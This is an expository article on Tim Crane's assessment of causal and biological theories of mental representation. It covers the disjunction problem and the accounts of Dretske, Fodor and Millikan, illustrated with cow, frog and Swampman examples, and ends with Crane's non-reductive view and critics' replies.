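# Tim Crane on causal and biological theories of mental representation

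## What mental representation is and why error is hard to explain

Mental representation is the capacity of thoughts, perceptions, desires and other mental states to be about things. A woman on a station platform who believes that the last train has gone has a belief about a train, even though the train may be miles away. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*, a term that has no special connection with intending to act. The *content* of a state is what it represents, or how it represents things as being. The content of the woman's belief is that the last train has gone. Different kinds of state can share a content, so another traveller might fear that the last train has gone.

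Tim Crane is a British philosopher who held the Knightbridge chair at Cambridge before moving to Central European University. His main treatment of the subject is *The Mechanical Mind* (1995; revised 2003 and 2016), an introduction to the philosophy of mind. It examines attempts by Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor, Ruth Millikan and others to explain representation through causes or biological functions. *On the Explanation of Intentionality* (Crane 2024) disputes the common assumption that a naturalist must provide an explanation of that kind.

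Intentionality extends beyond belief. In his Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intentionality* (1998), Crane considers pain, which is often cited as a mental state that is about nothing. Two pains might feel exactly alike except that one is in the left hand and the other in the right, and Crane counts this as a difference in what the pains are directed on. He allows that the nagging quality of a toothache may be something beyond its directedness, so he does not claim that intentionality is all there is to every mental state.

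### Thoughts and road signs

Things other than minds can have meaning. A red octagon at a junction means "stop" because people have settled on using it that way. If every highway authority agreed tomorrow that red octagons mark free parking, the sign would mean free parking, even though its metal and paint would be the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts such signs with thoughts. A person can think about stopping at a junction without needing a convention to give the thought its meaning.

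Signs, words and maps therefore have *derived* representation, which comes from their users, whereas *original* representation does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Some representation must be original, because interpreting a sign means having thoughts about it. If those thoughts got their content from a further act of interpretation, that act would need content too, and so on without end. Most philosophers in this debate think that minds have original representation, but they disagree about how minds come to have it.

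### The mechanical view

The question is pressing for anyone who thinks of the mind as part of nature. In the seventeenth century, Descartes treated animals as machines but placed the human mind outside the material world. Later philosophers who returned the mind to nature had to explain how thought could be part of it. Crane calls their general outlook the mechanical view of the mind. It holds that the mind is a causal mechanism, a natural part of living organisms, which works in regular ways. The view does not imply that the mind has cogs or that determinism is true. In *Consciousness and the mechanical mind*, a chapter of the 2003 edition, Crane finds it overwhelmingly plausible that the mind is a causal mechanism with effects in behaviour. He treats it as a matter of detail whether the mind is a computer and whether content can be reduced to something else.

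The view also doesn't require psychology to reduce to physics. The version of physicalism Crane finds most reasonable holds only that the fundamental physical facts fix all the others. That could be true even if nobody had any idea how the facts about a brain make one of its states a thought about trains.

It is hard to see how causes and effects alone could explain mental representation. The metal strip in a kettle's thermostat bends when the water heats it, but the strip is not about the water. A belief may be about a battle fought centuries ago, or about a burglar who does not exist, and no chain of causes runs from a non-existent burglar to anybody's brain. Beliefs can also be wrong, and Crane observes that the idea of representation carries with it the idea of correctness and incorrectness. But one event either causes another or does not, and a mere sequence of causes and effects seems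 to leave no room for a mistake.

Some philosophers respond by denying that intentionality is real. Others accept it as a basic feature of minds that needs no analysis, a position Crane is sympathetic to. According to his Routledge Encyclopedia entry, the orthodox approach among late twentieth-century analytic philosophers was to accept that intentionality is real and try to show that it consists in something more familiar. He illustrates this approach with Fodor's quip, "if aboutness is real, it must really be something else".

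### What a reduction has to supply

A *naturalistic reduction* of representation is a statement of the following form, with something informative in place of C:

*R represents S if and only if C.*

The "if" makes C sufficient for representation and the "only if" makes it necessary. C must not contain "means", "refers", "is true", "is about" or any other word that presupposes representation. Explaining what a thought means by what it is about would leave representation unexplained. Fodor at one point asked for slightly less. Robert Cummins, in *Covariance II*, a chapter of *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989), quotes him as asking, at minimum, for a sufficient condition stated without such words.

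Cummins thinks it is too easy to define representation in terms that don't presuppose it. Suppose someone says that a thing's temperature depends on its caloric, and defines caloric as whatever increases in a pan of tap water on a lit stove. The definition is not circular, and it may pick something out, but nobody learns from it what caloric is. Similarly, a reduction of representation might name the right mechanism without making it clearer why the workings of that mechanism amount to representing.

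Crane distinguishes *conceptual* from *naturalistic* definitions. *Crane on Causal account of Mental Representation*, a set of study notes by temazcal (2018), records that a reduction requires naturalistic conditions. A conceptual definition spells out what people already grasp when they use a word. For example, a widow is a woman whose spouse has died, and anyone who knows the word can confirm this without investigation. The chemist's account of water as H2O is naturalistic, since people talked competently about water for centuries without suspecting it.

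The kind of definition affects which objections count. A causal theorist can dismiss the objection that nobody has reliable causal links in mind when they use the word "about", just as the chemist can dismiss the corresponding objection about hydrogen. But under either kind of definition, the reduction is wrong if some state meets the condition without representing anything, or represents something without meeting the condition.

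### From measles to a causal theory

Causal theorists begin with cases in which one thing seems to mean another without anyone giving it that meaning, as in the famous example "Those spots mean measles." Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, called this the natural sense of "mean" and distinguished it from the sense in which three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full. He gave several tests for telling the two apart. One is that somebody, presumably the conductor, means something by the rings, but nobody means anything by the spots. The test most relevant to thought concerns truth. We cannot sensibly say that the spots meant measles but the patient did not have measles, though we can say that the three rings mean the bus is full but the conductor is mistaken.

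Grice doubted that causal tendencies could explain the kind of meaning the bell has. In his example, men often wear a tail coat when they expect to spend the evening dancing, and onlookers infer that they are going to a dance, but the coat does not mean "I am going to a dance" as a sentence would. Grice instead explained this kind of meaning in terms of the speaker's intention to produce a belief in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. This may be a good account of bells and sentences, but it does not explain how thoughts have content, because an intention already has content, and Grice did not set out to explain where that content comes from.

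Causal theories are attractive partly because the obvious alternative, resemblance, works poorly as an explanation of representation. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper did much to start the modern discussion, considered a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks as much like Trudy as like Judy. On his view, it is a picture of Judy because she played the right causal part in producing it.

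The crudest proposal would be that a mental state represents whatever causes it. temazcal's notes give two counterexamples. People can think about sheep when there are none around, for instance in bed. A sheep can also cause mental states that do not represent sheep, such as the bad temper of a walker it has just knocked over. The proposal leaves out regularity. Smoke is a sign of fire because the two generally occur together, and a single occurrence would not be enough to make it one.

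That suggests the simplest causal theory worth discussing, on which a type of mental state represents whatever it reliably covaries with. One state covaries with another, in this sense, if it reliably occurs when the other does. Sheep do not regularly put people in a bad temper, and many other things do, so the walker's mood does not represent sheep on this theory. If some other state occurs in the walker when and only when a sheep is in view, that state represents sheep. The account uses only causes and regularities, as the reduction required. Cummins discusses a closely related theory under Fodor's label, the "crude causal theory".

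### Cows, and horses at dusk

Imagine a farmer with a state, K, that occurs whenever a cow comes into view. K also occurs for 30% of the horses the farmer sees at dusk. Over a season the farmer sees 600 cows, 300 horses in daylight and 100 horses at dusk. K occurs for all 600 cows, 30 of the horses at dusk and none of the horses in daylight, or 630 times in total.

By common sense, K means *cow*, and the farmer mistook a horse for a cow 30 times. On the simplest causal theory, however, K represents whatever it covaries with best. A cow is present in 600 of the 630 cases in which K fires, or about 95%, while a cow or a horse at dusk is present in all of them. On this theory K therefore means *cow or horse at dusk*, and the farmer made no error when K fired in response to a horse.

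According to *Covariance II*, a link that looks unreliable under a loose description becomes reliable once the description is detailed enough. This answers the objection that K's link with horses is poor because 70 of the 100 horses at dusk did not set it off. Suppose the 30 that did were exactly those standing side-on, more than 200 metres away. Then at dusk every horse in that position set K off, and no other horse did.

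| Candidate content of K | When K fires, how often the content is true | When such an animal is in view, how often K fires | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 600 of 630 (95%) | 600 of 600 (100%) | 30 |
| Cow or horse at dusk | 630 of 630 (100%) | 630 of 700 (90%) | 0 |
| Cow or distant, side-on horse at dusk | 630 of 630 (100%) | 630 of 630 (100%) | 0 |

Another reply is that 95% is reliable enough. This does not explain why K should mean the worse match rather than the better one, and it makes content depend on irrelevant facts, such as how many cows the farmer owns. Suppose the farmer sells all but 20 of the cows and keeps the horses. Next season K fires 20 times for cows and 30 times for horses at dusk, so a cow is present for only 40% of the firings. K has apparently stopped meaning *cow* because of the sale, although nothing has changed in the farmer's head or eyesight.

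This is called the *disjunction problem* because, on this theory, any apparent mistake can be counted as correct by adding another "or" to the content. Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in 1984. It can arise in good light too. Someone who regularly takes shrews for mice has a state that shrews reliably cause, and so, on this theory, a state that is true of shrews. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists stranger causes, including LSD, brain tumours and well-placed electrodes, any of which might set off the state that ought to mean *dog*. A question about what kind of animal Fido is might also set it off, which resembles the earlier case of the person thinking of sheep while in bed. Whenever a dog causes the state by way of the eyes, a pattern on the retina causes it too, and covariation alone gives no reason to say that the state represents the dog rather than the pattern.

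The farmer's case makes things easier for the causal theory by stipulating that K fires for every cow in view. But cows can be out of view, behind a barn for example, and if some never set K off, the causal theorist has to explain why K means *cow* and not *cow of the sort that sets K off*. Cummins, like Fodor, regards this as the harder of the two problems. Replying that any cow would set K off given a fair chance seems to presuppose representation, because a fair chance would include the farmer's paying attention and drawing the right inferences.

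If a causal theorist accepted that K is never wrong, the farmer's actions would be hard to explain. When the farmer walks up to a horse at dusk with a milking pail, the natural explanation is that the farmer took it for a cow. A state that meant *cow or horse at dusk* would give nobody a reason to bring a pail. K would also be like the measles spots, which cannot mean measles in a healthy patient. Beliefs are more like the bus bell, since they keep their meaning when they are false. A theory of representation must therefore allow for *misrepresentation*, the representing of something as it is not, and the simplest causal theory does not allow for it.

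This argument aims to show that the simplest theory is false, not merely unsupported. It does not apply to every theory that appeals to causes, and Fodor, who did most to press it, later defended a causal theory of his own. The causal theorist needs a reason to count cows, but not horses, towards the content of K. The obvious reason is that K's firings for horses are mistakes, but they are mistakes only if K already means *cow*, which is what the theory is supposed to explain. Dretske, Fodor and Millikan each tried to distinguish the two cases without assuming what K means.

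## How Dretske, Fodor and Millikan explain error, and Crane's objections

Fred Dretske's first theory, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), requires a stricter link than ordinary covariation. A state carries the information that a cow is present only if the probability of a cow, given the state, is 1. A state that guarantees a cow also guarantees an animal, so it carries many pieces of information at once. Dretske identified the state's content with the most specific of these, as Cummins explains in the chapter *Covariance III* of *Meaning and Mental Representation*.

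The farmer's state K fails this test for cows, since the probability of a cow, given K, is only about 0.95. The probability of a cow or a distant, side-on horse at dusk is 1, so that is the information K carries, and the farmer again makes no mistakes. Demanding certainty also makes the disjunction problem worse. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, considers a thermometer that might have a small hole in its glass. If some of the alcohol has leaked out, the column may stand at the 10-degree mark when the air is at 12. A reading of 10 therefore guarantees only that the glass is sound and the temperature is 10 degrees, or that there is a hole of a certain size and the temperature is somewhat higher, with further alternatives for everything else that could disturb the column.

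Dretske explained error by appealing to a learning period. Suppose a parent taught the farmer about cows in childhood, pointing out cows and horses in a sunlit field and correcting the child until K fired only for cows. During the lessons, the probability of a cow, given K, was 1. If the lessons settled what K means, then the farmer makes a mistake when a horse sets off K at dusk years later, which fits common sense.

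In 1984, Fodor raised two objections to Dretske's appeal to a learning period. The first is that people go on correcting their use of a concept for years, with no clear point at which learning stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a fairly technical difficulty, and Dretske could perhaps accept a vague boundary. The second objection is more serious. If a horse had wandered past at dusk during the lessons, K would have fired. The child therefore acquired a tendency to respond to cows and to horses at dusk, and we could just as well say that this is what the child learned to represent. The parent meant to teach the child about cows, but that intention already has content, so the theory can't use it to explain content.

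### Ideal conditions

A causal theorist might hold that K represents cows if, in ideal conditions, K would fire when and only when a cow was in view. If ideal conditions include daylight, the farmer's response to a horse at dusk counts as an error. Dennis Stampe proposed something similar in 1977, and Dretske's early theory also made information relative to background conditions. For example, a tree's rings show its age provided the weather has been normal.

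The theorist must list the ideal conditions, such as daylight, a short distance and an alert observer. Defining them as the conditions in which the farmer represents cows correctly would assume what the theory has to explain. But as Ryder points out, good light helps people recognise tubas and prevents them from seeing stars. Daylight belongs on the list for K only because K is about cows, so the theorist has to know K's content already to draw up the list. Cummins doubts that anyone can complete such a list in naturalistic terms, and he denies that ideal conditions would remove all error.

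Fodor noticed that even an acceptable list would not explain why K, if it means *cow* in daylight, should also mean *cow* at dusk. If it meant *cow or horse* at dusk, the farmer would again never be wrong.

The most promising reply appeals to biological function. Because kidneys have a function, a physiologist can describe the conditions under which they work properly without mentioning representation. If K also had a function, the relevant conditions would be those in which K performs it.

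### Dretske's later theory

Dretske developed this idea in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate it with a friend's garage door that opens on a warm day. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. That explains why the door opened then, but not why anyone connected a thermostat to it. Perhaps the friend had found that opening the door cools the house. Dretske calls an explanation of the wiring a structuring explanation.

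Animals can acquire their wiring without an engineer. A rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Some state of its brain, C, occurs when the light is on, and at first C has no effect on the rat's paw. As the rewards accumulate, C comes to control the pressing, and it does so because it indicates the light. On Dretske's view, C thereby gains the function of indicating the light, and so represents it:

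*C represents F if C has the function of indicating F, which it gains by coming to control a movement because it indicates F.*

If an electrical fault in the brain later sets off C in the dark, C fails to do its job and the rat misrepresents the light as on.

This theory handles the farmer example better than the first one. K came to control the fetching of the milking pail because K occurred when cows were present, and cows gave milk. The horses gave none, so K's link with horses played no part in giving it this role. This is a reason to say that K represents cows and not horses, and it doesn't depend on what a teacher intended.

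However, a state indicates many things at once. When K began to control what the farmer did with the pail, it indicated a pattern on his retina as well as a cow, and the pattern also helps explain how K got its role. Lockery and Stich also question the scope of Dretske's account. They find that it fits what neuroscientists know about conditioning in animals, but they deny that it captures human thought. The farmer's belief that Napoleon lost at Waterloo does not control any particular movement, and it is hard to say what reward could have connected it to one.

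### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor did without functions, lessons and ideal conditions. He proposed that the wrong causes of a state depend on the right one. Applied to the farmer, the condition set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that K means *cow* if:

1. it is a law that cows cause K;
2. anything else that causes K does so only because cows cause K, whereas cows do not cause K only because the other thing does;
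3. this dependence holds at a given time, and is not just a matter of how K came about.

The third clause deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation is not a thought about food.

Horses at dusk set off K because they look like cows in poor light. Fodor reasons that these horses would not set off K if cows didn't. But the farmer could learn to recognise horses by their gait, so that horses no longer set off K but cows still did. So K means *cow*, and all 30 firings for horses are errors. Selling most of the herd does not change this, because the condition does not depend on how often each animal turns up.

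Cummins disputes the first of these two claims. His own example concerns shrews and mice, but the argument also applies to cows and horses. An animal sets off K by having a cowish look. If cows stopped setting off K because that look no longer had any effect, horses at dusk would stop too, as Fodor needs. But if cows stopped because a disease had altered their appearance, horses at dusk would still have the cowish look and would still set off K. To get the right result, Fodor has to imagine that cows stop setting off K because the look no longer triggers it, but that horses stop because they no longer have the look. Cummins admits that he has no conclusive argument against doing this, but he thinks a condition that needs such careful handling no longer explains why K means *cow*.

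Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a well-placed electrode could set off K even if cows could not, contrary to the second clause. Since Fodor offered only a sufficient condition, this would show that his theory applies to hardly any states in a real brain, not that it is false.

The more basic doubt is whether asymmetric dependence explains the difference between right and wrong causes or only restates it. K is a pattern of activity in neurons, and many things can make neurons fire, so Fodor needs to explain why horses can cause K only because cows can. The obvious answer is that K means *cow* and the farmer mistakes horses for cows. But that answer assumes K's meaning, which the dependence was supposed to explain. Shea (2013) makes this complaint in *Naturalising Representational Content*, noting that Fodor never explained where the dependence comes from.

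Fodor's defenders can reply that the three clauses mention only laws and causes, and that the animals' shared appearance explains the dependence without appealing to meaning. This reply is incomplete, because a shared appearance gives no reason to favor cows over horses as what K is about. We count the horse as the error because we already know what K is about. The objection leaves Fodor's theory unsupported as an explanation, although it does not prove the condition false.

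In another of Cummins's examples, the children of a certain tribe must learn to catch a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews. One girl, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and could not tell one from a shrew. Cummins thinks that the state she acquires still means *mouse*, although its causal link to mice is no more basic than its link to shrews. He draws instead on an idea from Ruth Millikan, that the tribe passes the state on to its children because of the state's connection with mice.

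### Millikan and the frog

For Millikan, a trait's *proper function* is what earlier traits of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept our ancestors alive, so a heart fails to perform its proper function if it cannot pump, but not if it is quiet. In *Naturalizing Intentionality* (2014), Millikan also attributes proper functions to things that genes don't pass on, including copied tools, habits learned by trial and error, and customs that people pick up without knowing why. K could therefore have a proper function even though nobody inherits a cow-detector.

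To find the content of a state, Millikan looks at the mechanism that uses it, often called the consumer. Honeybees give the standard example, which Shea also uses. A bee dances in the hive, and the bees that follow the dance fly off to a particular place. In the past, such flights fed the hive when there was nectar at that place, so the dance represents nectar as being there. Roughly:

*R represents that p if the mechanism that uses R has a proper function, and p is the circumstance that explains how R helped it to perform that function in the past.*

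The farmer's trips with the pail produced milk when a cow was there but not when a horse was. K therefore represents a cow, and still does after the herd is sold, when it fires mostly for horses. Reliability matters much less for Millikan than for Dretske. A rabbit's alarm state might go off for nine harmless shadows for every fox and still mean that a predator is near, because its successes explain why rabbits have it. The theory also avoids the problem with ideal conditions, since the relevant conditions are those that held when the mechanism succeeded.

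The usual test case is a frog, which flicks out its tongue at small dark things that move past it. In the wild most of these are flies, but a frog will also snap at a lead pellet. There are at least three candidates for what the state causing the snap represents.

| Candidate content | Is the snap at the pellet an error? | Reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Small dark thing | No | The frog's eye responds to such things whether or not they are flies |
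| Fly | Yes | The frog's ancestors lived by catching flies |
| Frog food | Yes | Flies helped the ancestors only because they were nourishing |

Fodor argued that natural selection cannot distinguish between contents of this kind. If every small dark thing in a pond were a fly, the frogs that caught flies would be the same frogs that caught small dark things, and would leave the same descendants. Millikan replies that frogs were not fed by darkness, so an explanation of how snapping helped them survive has to mention what they swallowed. This seems to rule out *small dark thing*, but it may also rule out *fly*, since a fly without nutrients would have been no use. The philosopher Nicholas Agar similarly argued that what matters to a rabbit that freezes when it sees a dog is that the dog is a predator. Millikan's theory therefore favours *frog food*, with the odd result that a frog makes a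 mistake when it snaps at a poisonous fly. Karen Neander, who also defends a teleological theory, prefers *small dark thing*, because a frog that snaps at a pellet has nothing wrong with its eyesight.

Perhaps none of the English phrases fits, because a frog's states are not as precise as our words. That is reasonable for frogs but harder to accept for people, whose thoughts do draw such distinctions. Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, denies that any causal or teleological theory picks out contents as fine-grained as these. The farmer's trips succeeded because the animal gave milk, so K might mean *source of milk*. A goat in milk would then make K true, and a dry cow would make it false. Millikan's defenders can reply that the farmer also relies on K when herding, breeding and selling animals, and that only *cow* explains success in all of these.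 The frog has no comparable range of uses to settle what its state represents.

Shea's more recent defence changes what a theory is supposed to deliver. He suggests starting with particular systems that psychologists and neuroscientists already explain successfully, and working out what content must be for those explanations to succeed. What gives a state its content may then differ from one system to another. This makes the frog example less of a problem, but it means giving up the single "if and only if" that a reduction was meant to supply.

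### Selection, survival and Swampman

Many thoughts have no evident bearing on survival. It is hard to believe that anyone's ancestors left more children because they represented prime numbers correctly. The theory also assumes that mental capacities were selected for what they do, but some traits are by-products. Fodor doubted that natural selection could shape anything as detailed as individual representations. He argued that if it did, people would be born with ideas of cars and skyscrapers.

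The best reply is that selection does not have to work on each thought separately. It may have favoured general mechanisms for learning and for combining concepts, while trial and error or copying gave particular concepts their functions. This answers the point about skyscrapers, but it relies on a history that nobody has traced for most concepts. And if our ability to do mathematics turned out to be a by-product, a teleological theorist would need another source for its function. These objections question the evidence for the theory but do not describe a thought that it gets wrong.

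Swampman is meant to be such a counterexample. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical duplicate of a living man. Suppose the man is the farmer, and his duplicate walks to the field and reaches for the pail when a cow appears. The duplicate has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so none of its states has a proper function, and on Millikan's theory none of them is about cows. Many people find this incredible. On Fodor's theory, the duplicate's K is about cows, because what K is about depends only on how cows and K are connected now.

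Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, reports the main reply, from Millikan and David Papineau, that a teleological theory offers a naturalistic definition of representation, not a conceptual one. Our sense that Swampman thinks may be as unreliable as the sense that anything that looks like water must be water. Lalor supports the reply with an example. If a man has a heart attack just as his duplicate appears, something is wrong with the man's heart, but the duplicate's "heart" was never supposed to do anything. In the same way, the duplicate's visual system isn't supposed to detect anything.

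Even so, the reply works only if Swampman lacks thoughts, since a counterexample refutes a definition of either kind. Lalor looks for a middle position. If Swampman starts waving his hand at a fly, he will keep waving only if a fly is there to guide him, and Lalor argues that this brief contact can give his states content without generations of selection. That makes the result easier to accept, but Swampman still has no thoughts in his first instant.

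### Crane on complex concepts and things that do not exist

Crane thinks that reductive theories have had trouble explaining error, and he has another objection that would apply even if one of them succeeded. The theories are designed for very simple concepts, such as *water*, *food* and *predator*, and their defenders tend to treat other concepts as details to work out once the simple ones are explained. But a farmer also has thoughts about inflation, justice and the number of days until Easter, and it is far from obvious what reliable cause or past benefit could give those thoughts their content.

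Crane is more cautious about the objection that causes alone leave no room for correctness and incorrectness. He does not think it shows that the mechanisms underlying representation are not causal. Millikan partly explains correctness, since a thing with a function can fail to perform it. For the same reason, according to the abstract of her *Naturalizing intentionality*, minds are not the only things that can be related to something non-existent. A stomach, for example, has the purpose of digesting food even when no food arrives. But she adds that stomachs are not about anything. A stomach that fails to digest a meal is not mistaken about the meal, so failure of function can be at most part of what makes a belief false.

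Thoughts about things that do not exist are a direct test of the causal theories. No unicorn has ever caused anyone to think of unicorns, and no teacher could have used one in a lesson. Fodor can answer that a law may hold without instances, so unicorns would cause the thought if there were any. This answer is less convincing for the largest prime number, which could not exist. Millikan faces a similar difficulty, because no past success depended on the presence of a unicorn.

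The strongest reply for all three philosophers is that the concept of a unicorn is complex, so a person who has the concepts of a horse and a horn can form it without meeting a unicorn. A thought about a burglar who isn't there is even easier to explain, since real burglars give the concept its content. But the reply requires an account of how thoughts get their contents from the concepts that make them up, and that account has to cover *number*, *largest* and *not* as well as *horse* and *horn*. Crane thinks the reductive theorists have put off giving this account.

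## Crane's case that representation needs no reduction

If none of these theories works, it follows only that nobody has yet reduced representation to causes or functions. A reduction might still be needed. For centuries no one could say what water consists of, but it would have been a mistake to infer that water is a basic substance.

Philosophers disagree about how badly the reductive theories have done. In *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, Piccinini (2023) rejects Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget's verdict that there has been little progress. He proposes, in part, that brain systems can recombine representations and track how far the results depart from their background simulation of the world, which may help explain thoughts about unicorns. He admits that much remains to be done. Hegarty (2021), in *A Dilemma for Naturalistic Theories of Intentionality*, is less hopeful.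 The existing theories seem to imply that tree rings and saliva represent things, so anyone who defines the mental as whatever has original representation would have to count tree rings as mental. Hegarty still considers a naturalistic account of the mind a pressing problem, but Crane, in his recent work, questions the demand for such an account.

### Representation as a basic notion

In the second edition of *The Mechanical Mind*, Crane suggests that representation may have to be a basic concept in the theory of mind, one that is not analysed further. The third edition has a chapter entitled "A non-reductive approach". There can still be plenty to say about a basic notion. Geometry, for example, can leave "point" undefined and still prove a great deal about points. A theory of mind could likewise explain how beliefs lead to actions, or how memory differs from perception, while using the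 notion of representation throughout.

Treating representation as basic changes what a theorist has to explain about error. Dretske, Fodor and Millikan tried to derive correctness and incorrectness from causes or functions. For Crane, the idea of representation already includes the idea of correctness, so if one is basic, the other is too. Once we grant that the farmer's state K represents an animal as a cow, it follows that K is wrong if the animal is a horse, and no further fact has to make it wrong. But the view does not explain why K means *cow* rather than *cow or horse at dusk*, and it gives up the search for a general formula that would settle such cases.

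Crane still accepts that the mechanisms underlying representation are causal, so his view does not put the mind outside nature. He doubts only that an account of these mechanisms must also yield a definition of representation. In the book, he concludes only that the mechanical view of the mind may not need a conceptual reduction. This leaves open whether someone will find a naturalistic one.

### The question of aboutness

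In *On the Explanation of Intentionality*, Crane asks what makes a mental state about anything at all, which he calls the question of aboutness. He says that philosophers widely expect a naturalistic explanation of intentionality to answer this question, and that they require the answer to use no intentional notions and to apply in broadly the same way to perception, desire, intention and the rest.

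The demand for uniformity is hard to meet. Seeing a cow normally has a cow among its causes, but wanting a cow often comes from not having one, and an intention to buy a cow comes before the purchase. A theory that works for seeing will need much adjustment to fit wanting and intending.

Crane argues that neither condition is compulsory for a naturalist. One reason to doubt the demand for uniformity comes from his replies to critics of an earlier essay collection. Crane (2016), in *Aspects of Psychologism*, describes intentionality as an abstract way of classifying memory, perception, imagination and other capacities, all of which have objects. He denies that these capacities must share a single natural property. If they don't, there may be nothing for a uniform answer to describe.

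He also argues that the question of aboutness has no general motivation. Many philosophers would say that Hilary Putnam supplied one in 1981.

### Putnam's ant

Putnam imagined an ant that crawls across the sand and happens to trace a line resembling a caricature of Winston Churchill. He denied that the line is a picture of Churchill. Resemblance is not sufficient for representation, and it is not necessary either, since the word "Churchill" looks nothing like the man. Bordini, in *Something about the Question of Aboutness*, a commentary on Crane's article, gives Crane's reconstruction of the argument that Putnam built on this case:

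1. No physical representation, such as a picture or a word, represents intrinsically, that is, by its own nature.
2. Mental representations are like physical ones in how they come to represent.
3. So mental representations do not represent intrinsically either.
4. So some connection that is not part of their own nature must link them to what they represent.

Anyone who reaches step 4 will want to know what the connection is, and reliable causes and proper functions are natural candidates.

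Crane does not dispute premise 1, but he rejects premise 2. We can describe the line in the sand completely without mentioning Churchill, and then ask what could connect the line to him. Premise 2 assumes that a thought also divides into something that represents, which philosophers call the *vehicle*, and what it represents. It is not obvious that the farmer's thought of a cow contains a vehicle that could just as well have been about something else.

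According to Bordini, Crane finds two reasons why people make this assumption. One is physicalism. If a thought is an event in the brain, then the firing of neurons is the vehicle and the cow is what it represents. The other is what Crane calls *anti-psychologism*, which models thoughts on sentences. Crane considers both views legitimate but optional. He adds that either would make Putnam's argument redundant, because a physicalist already believes, without Putnam's ant example, that brain events are not intrinsically about anything.

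Crane's argument shows at most that premise 2 lacks support, not that thoughts represent intrinsically. It also does little to help physicalists, who include many of those seeking a reduction. Crane has a different starting point, and in slides for a 2017 workshop in Cambridge called for approaches to the mind that are explicitly non-physicalist, or that at least do not begin with the question of physicalism.

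### Are thoughts like sentences?

In an earlier essay, *In Defence of Psychologism* (2012), Crane argues against anti-psychologism and treats Fodor's programme as an example of it. The programme began with the idea that a belief relates a person to a proposition, an abstract object that is true or false. To explain how a brain could be related to an abstract object, Fodor and others supposed that the brain contains sentences in a "language of thought". They then had to explain how those sentences get their meaning, which Fodor tried to do with his theory of asymmetric dependence.

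Crane thinks that much of mental life doesn't fit this model. Someone can picture a pig in the garden without imagining *that* there is a pig in the garden, and so without imagining anything false. Seeing a pig also differs from visualising one, and Crane finds no good reason to compare this to the difference between two sentences with the same message. Blurred vision makes things look different, even if the experience would be correct under the same conditions as a clear one.

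In his 2016 replies, Crane compares propositions to the numbers we use for weights. We can truly say that a sack is related to the number 50, but only because we measure weight in kilograms. The sack would be just as heavy if nobody had invented numbers. Similarly, he thinks it can be true that a believer is related to a proposition, but that it is true because of how we describe believers.

These examples make a good case that a theory of propositions would not be a complete theory of intentionality. They are a weaker objection to premise 2, because a painting of a pig is not a sentence either, yet it has a vehicle, the paint on the canvas. The imagined pig also fits poorly with Crane's earlier claim that representation essentially involves correctness and incorrectness, since someone who merely pictures a pig does not seem to get anything right or wrong.

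### The explanations Crane would accept

Crane bases his realism about the mind on psychological capacities such as memory, perception and imagination. Psychologists and neuroscientists can investigate the mechanisms these capacities depend on, but he denies that we should assume in advance that the mechanisms are computational. Explanations that appeal to these capacities can use intentional notions from the start. For example, a psychologist might say that a farmer mistakes horses for cows at dusk because dim light hides their manes and the farmer expects cows in that field. Few people would reject this explanation for lacking a causal definition of "expects".

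Research may also change the list of capacities. Crane thinks that vision, language, intention and decision-making will stay on the list, but that scientists will need to divide broader categories such as emotion and reasoning into narrower ones.

Crane is equally wary of general theories about what fixes the object of a thought. He thinks that a person can hallucinate the Eiffel Tower only after seeing it or a picture of it, and that an Icelandic fisherman who has never met Crane's mother cannot hallucinate her. So past contact matters in some cases, but Crane declines to make it a general condition because people think about so many kinds of thing, including things that do not exist. A causal theorist could fairly ask why contact matters for the tower if no wider principle explains it.

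### Bordini's objections

The Australasian Philosophical Review invited responses to Crane from Davide Bordini, Laura Gow, Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Justine Kingsbury. Bordini argues that we can accept premise 2 without being physicalists or modelling thoughts on sentences. Descartes and Locke were dualists, but on Bordini's reading they took ideas to be vehicles and wondered what makes them about things outside the mind. Descartes noted that an engraving often represents a circle better with an oval than with another circle, so images in the brain need not resemble their objects. Hume modelled ideas on pictures rather than words.

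These examples suggest that Crane's list of reasons for premise 2 is too short. They are less of a threat to his broader conclusion that the question of aboutness arises only for people with particular views about the mind. The belief that minds contain picture-like ideas is another such view, which a philosopher need not hold.

Bordini's next argument avoids this reply because it is purely methodological. Bordini proposes that we assume representation is a single phenomenon unless someone proves otherwise, so premise 2 holds by default. Crane could respond that we already know signs and thoughts differ in one way, since signs get their content from interpreters and thoughts cannot all do so without an infinite regress. But this doesn't settle the matter, because a thought might need no interpreter and still depend on a causal link to the world.

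Bordini himself suggests a better reason, taken from Uriah Kriegel, for treating thoughts as an exception. Imagine a brain that has been in a vat since birth and that, by chance, receives the same stimulation as yours. Whenever you see an apple, the brain has an experience that it could not tell apart from yours. In one sense, which Kriegel calls subjective, both experiences represent an apple. In another, objective sense, the brain's experience represents whatever reliably causes it, which is a state of the machine attached to the vat. The theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan seem suited only to objective representation. If experiences represent subjectively by their nature, premise 2 is false.

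Even so, Bordini thinks a narrower question remains about what makes mental states refer to things in the external world. A theory of intentionality should say something about this, because it is hard to see how thoughts with no link to cows could help anyone milk one.

In *Explaining Intentionality*, Crane (2024) answers his commentators together, under the themes of reductionism, metaphysics and methodology. His 2016 replies already bear on Bordini's narrower question. There he accepts that two experiences can seem the same and have different objects, and so that appearances alone do not settle what a thought refers to. He denies only that there is a general theory of what does settle it. Bordini's point about milking shows that successful action needs some explanation that mentions the world, but not that one explanation must cover every case or that the explanation must avoid intentional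 notions.

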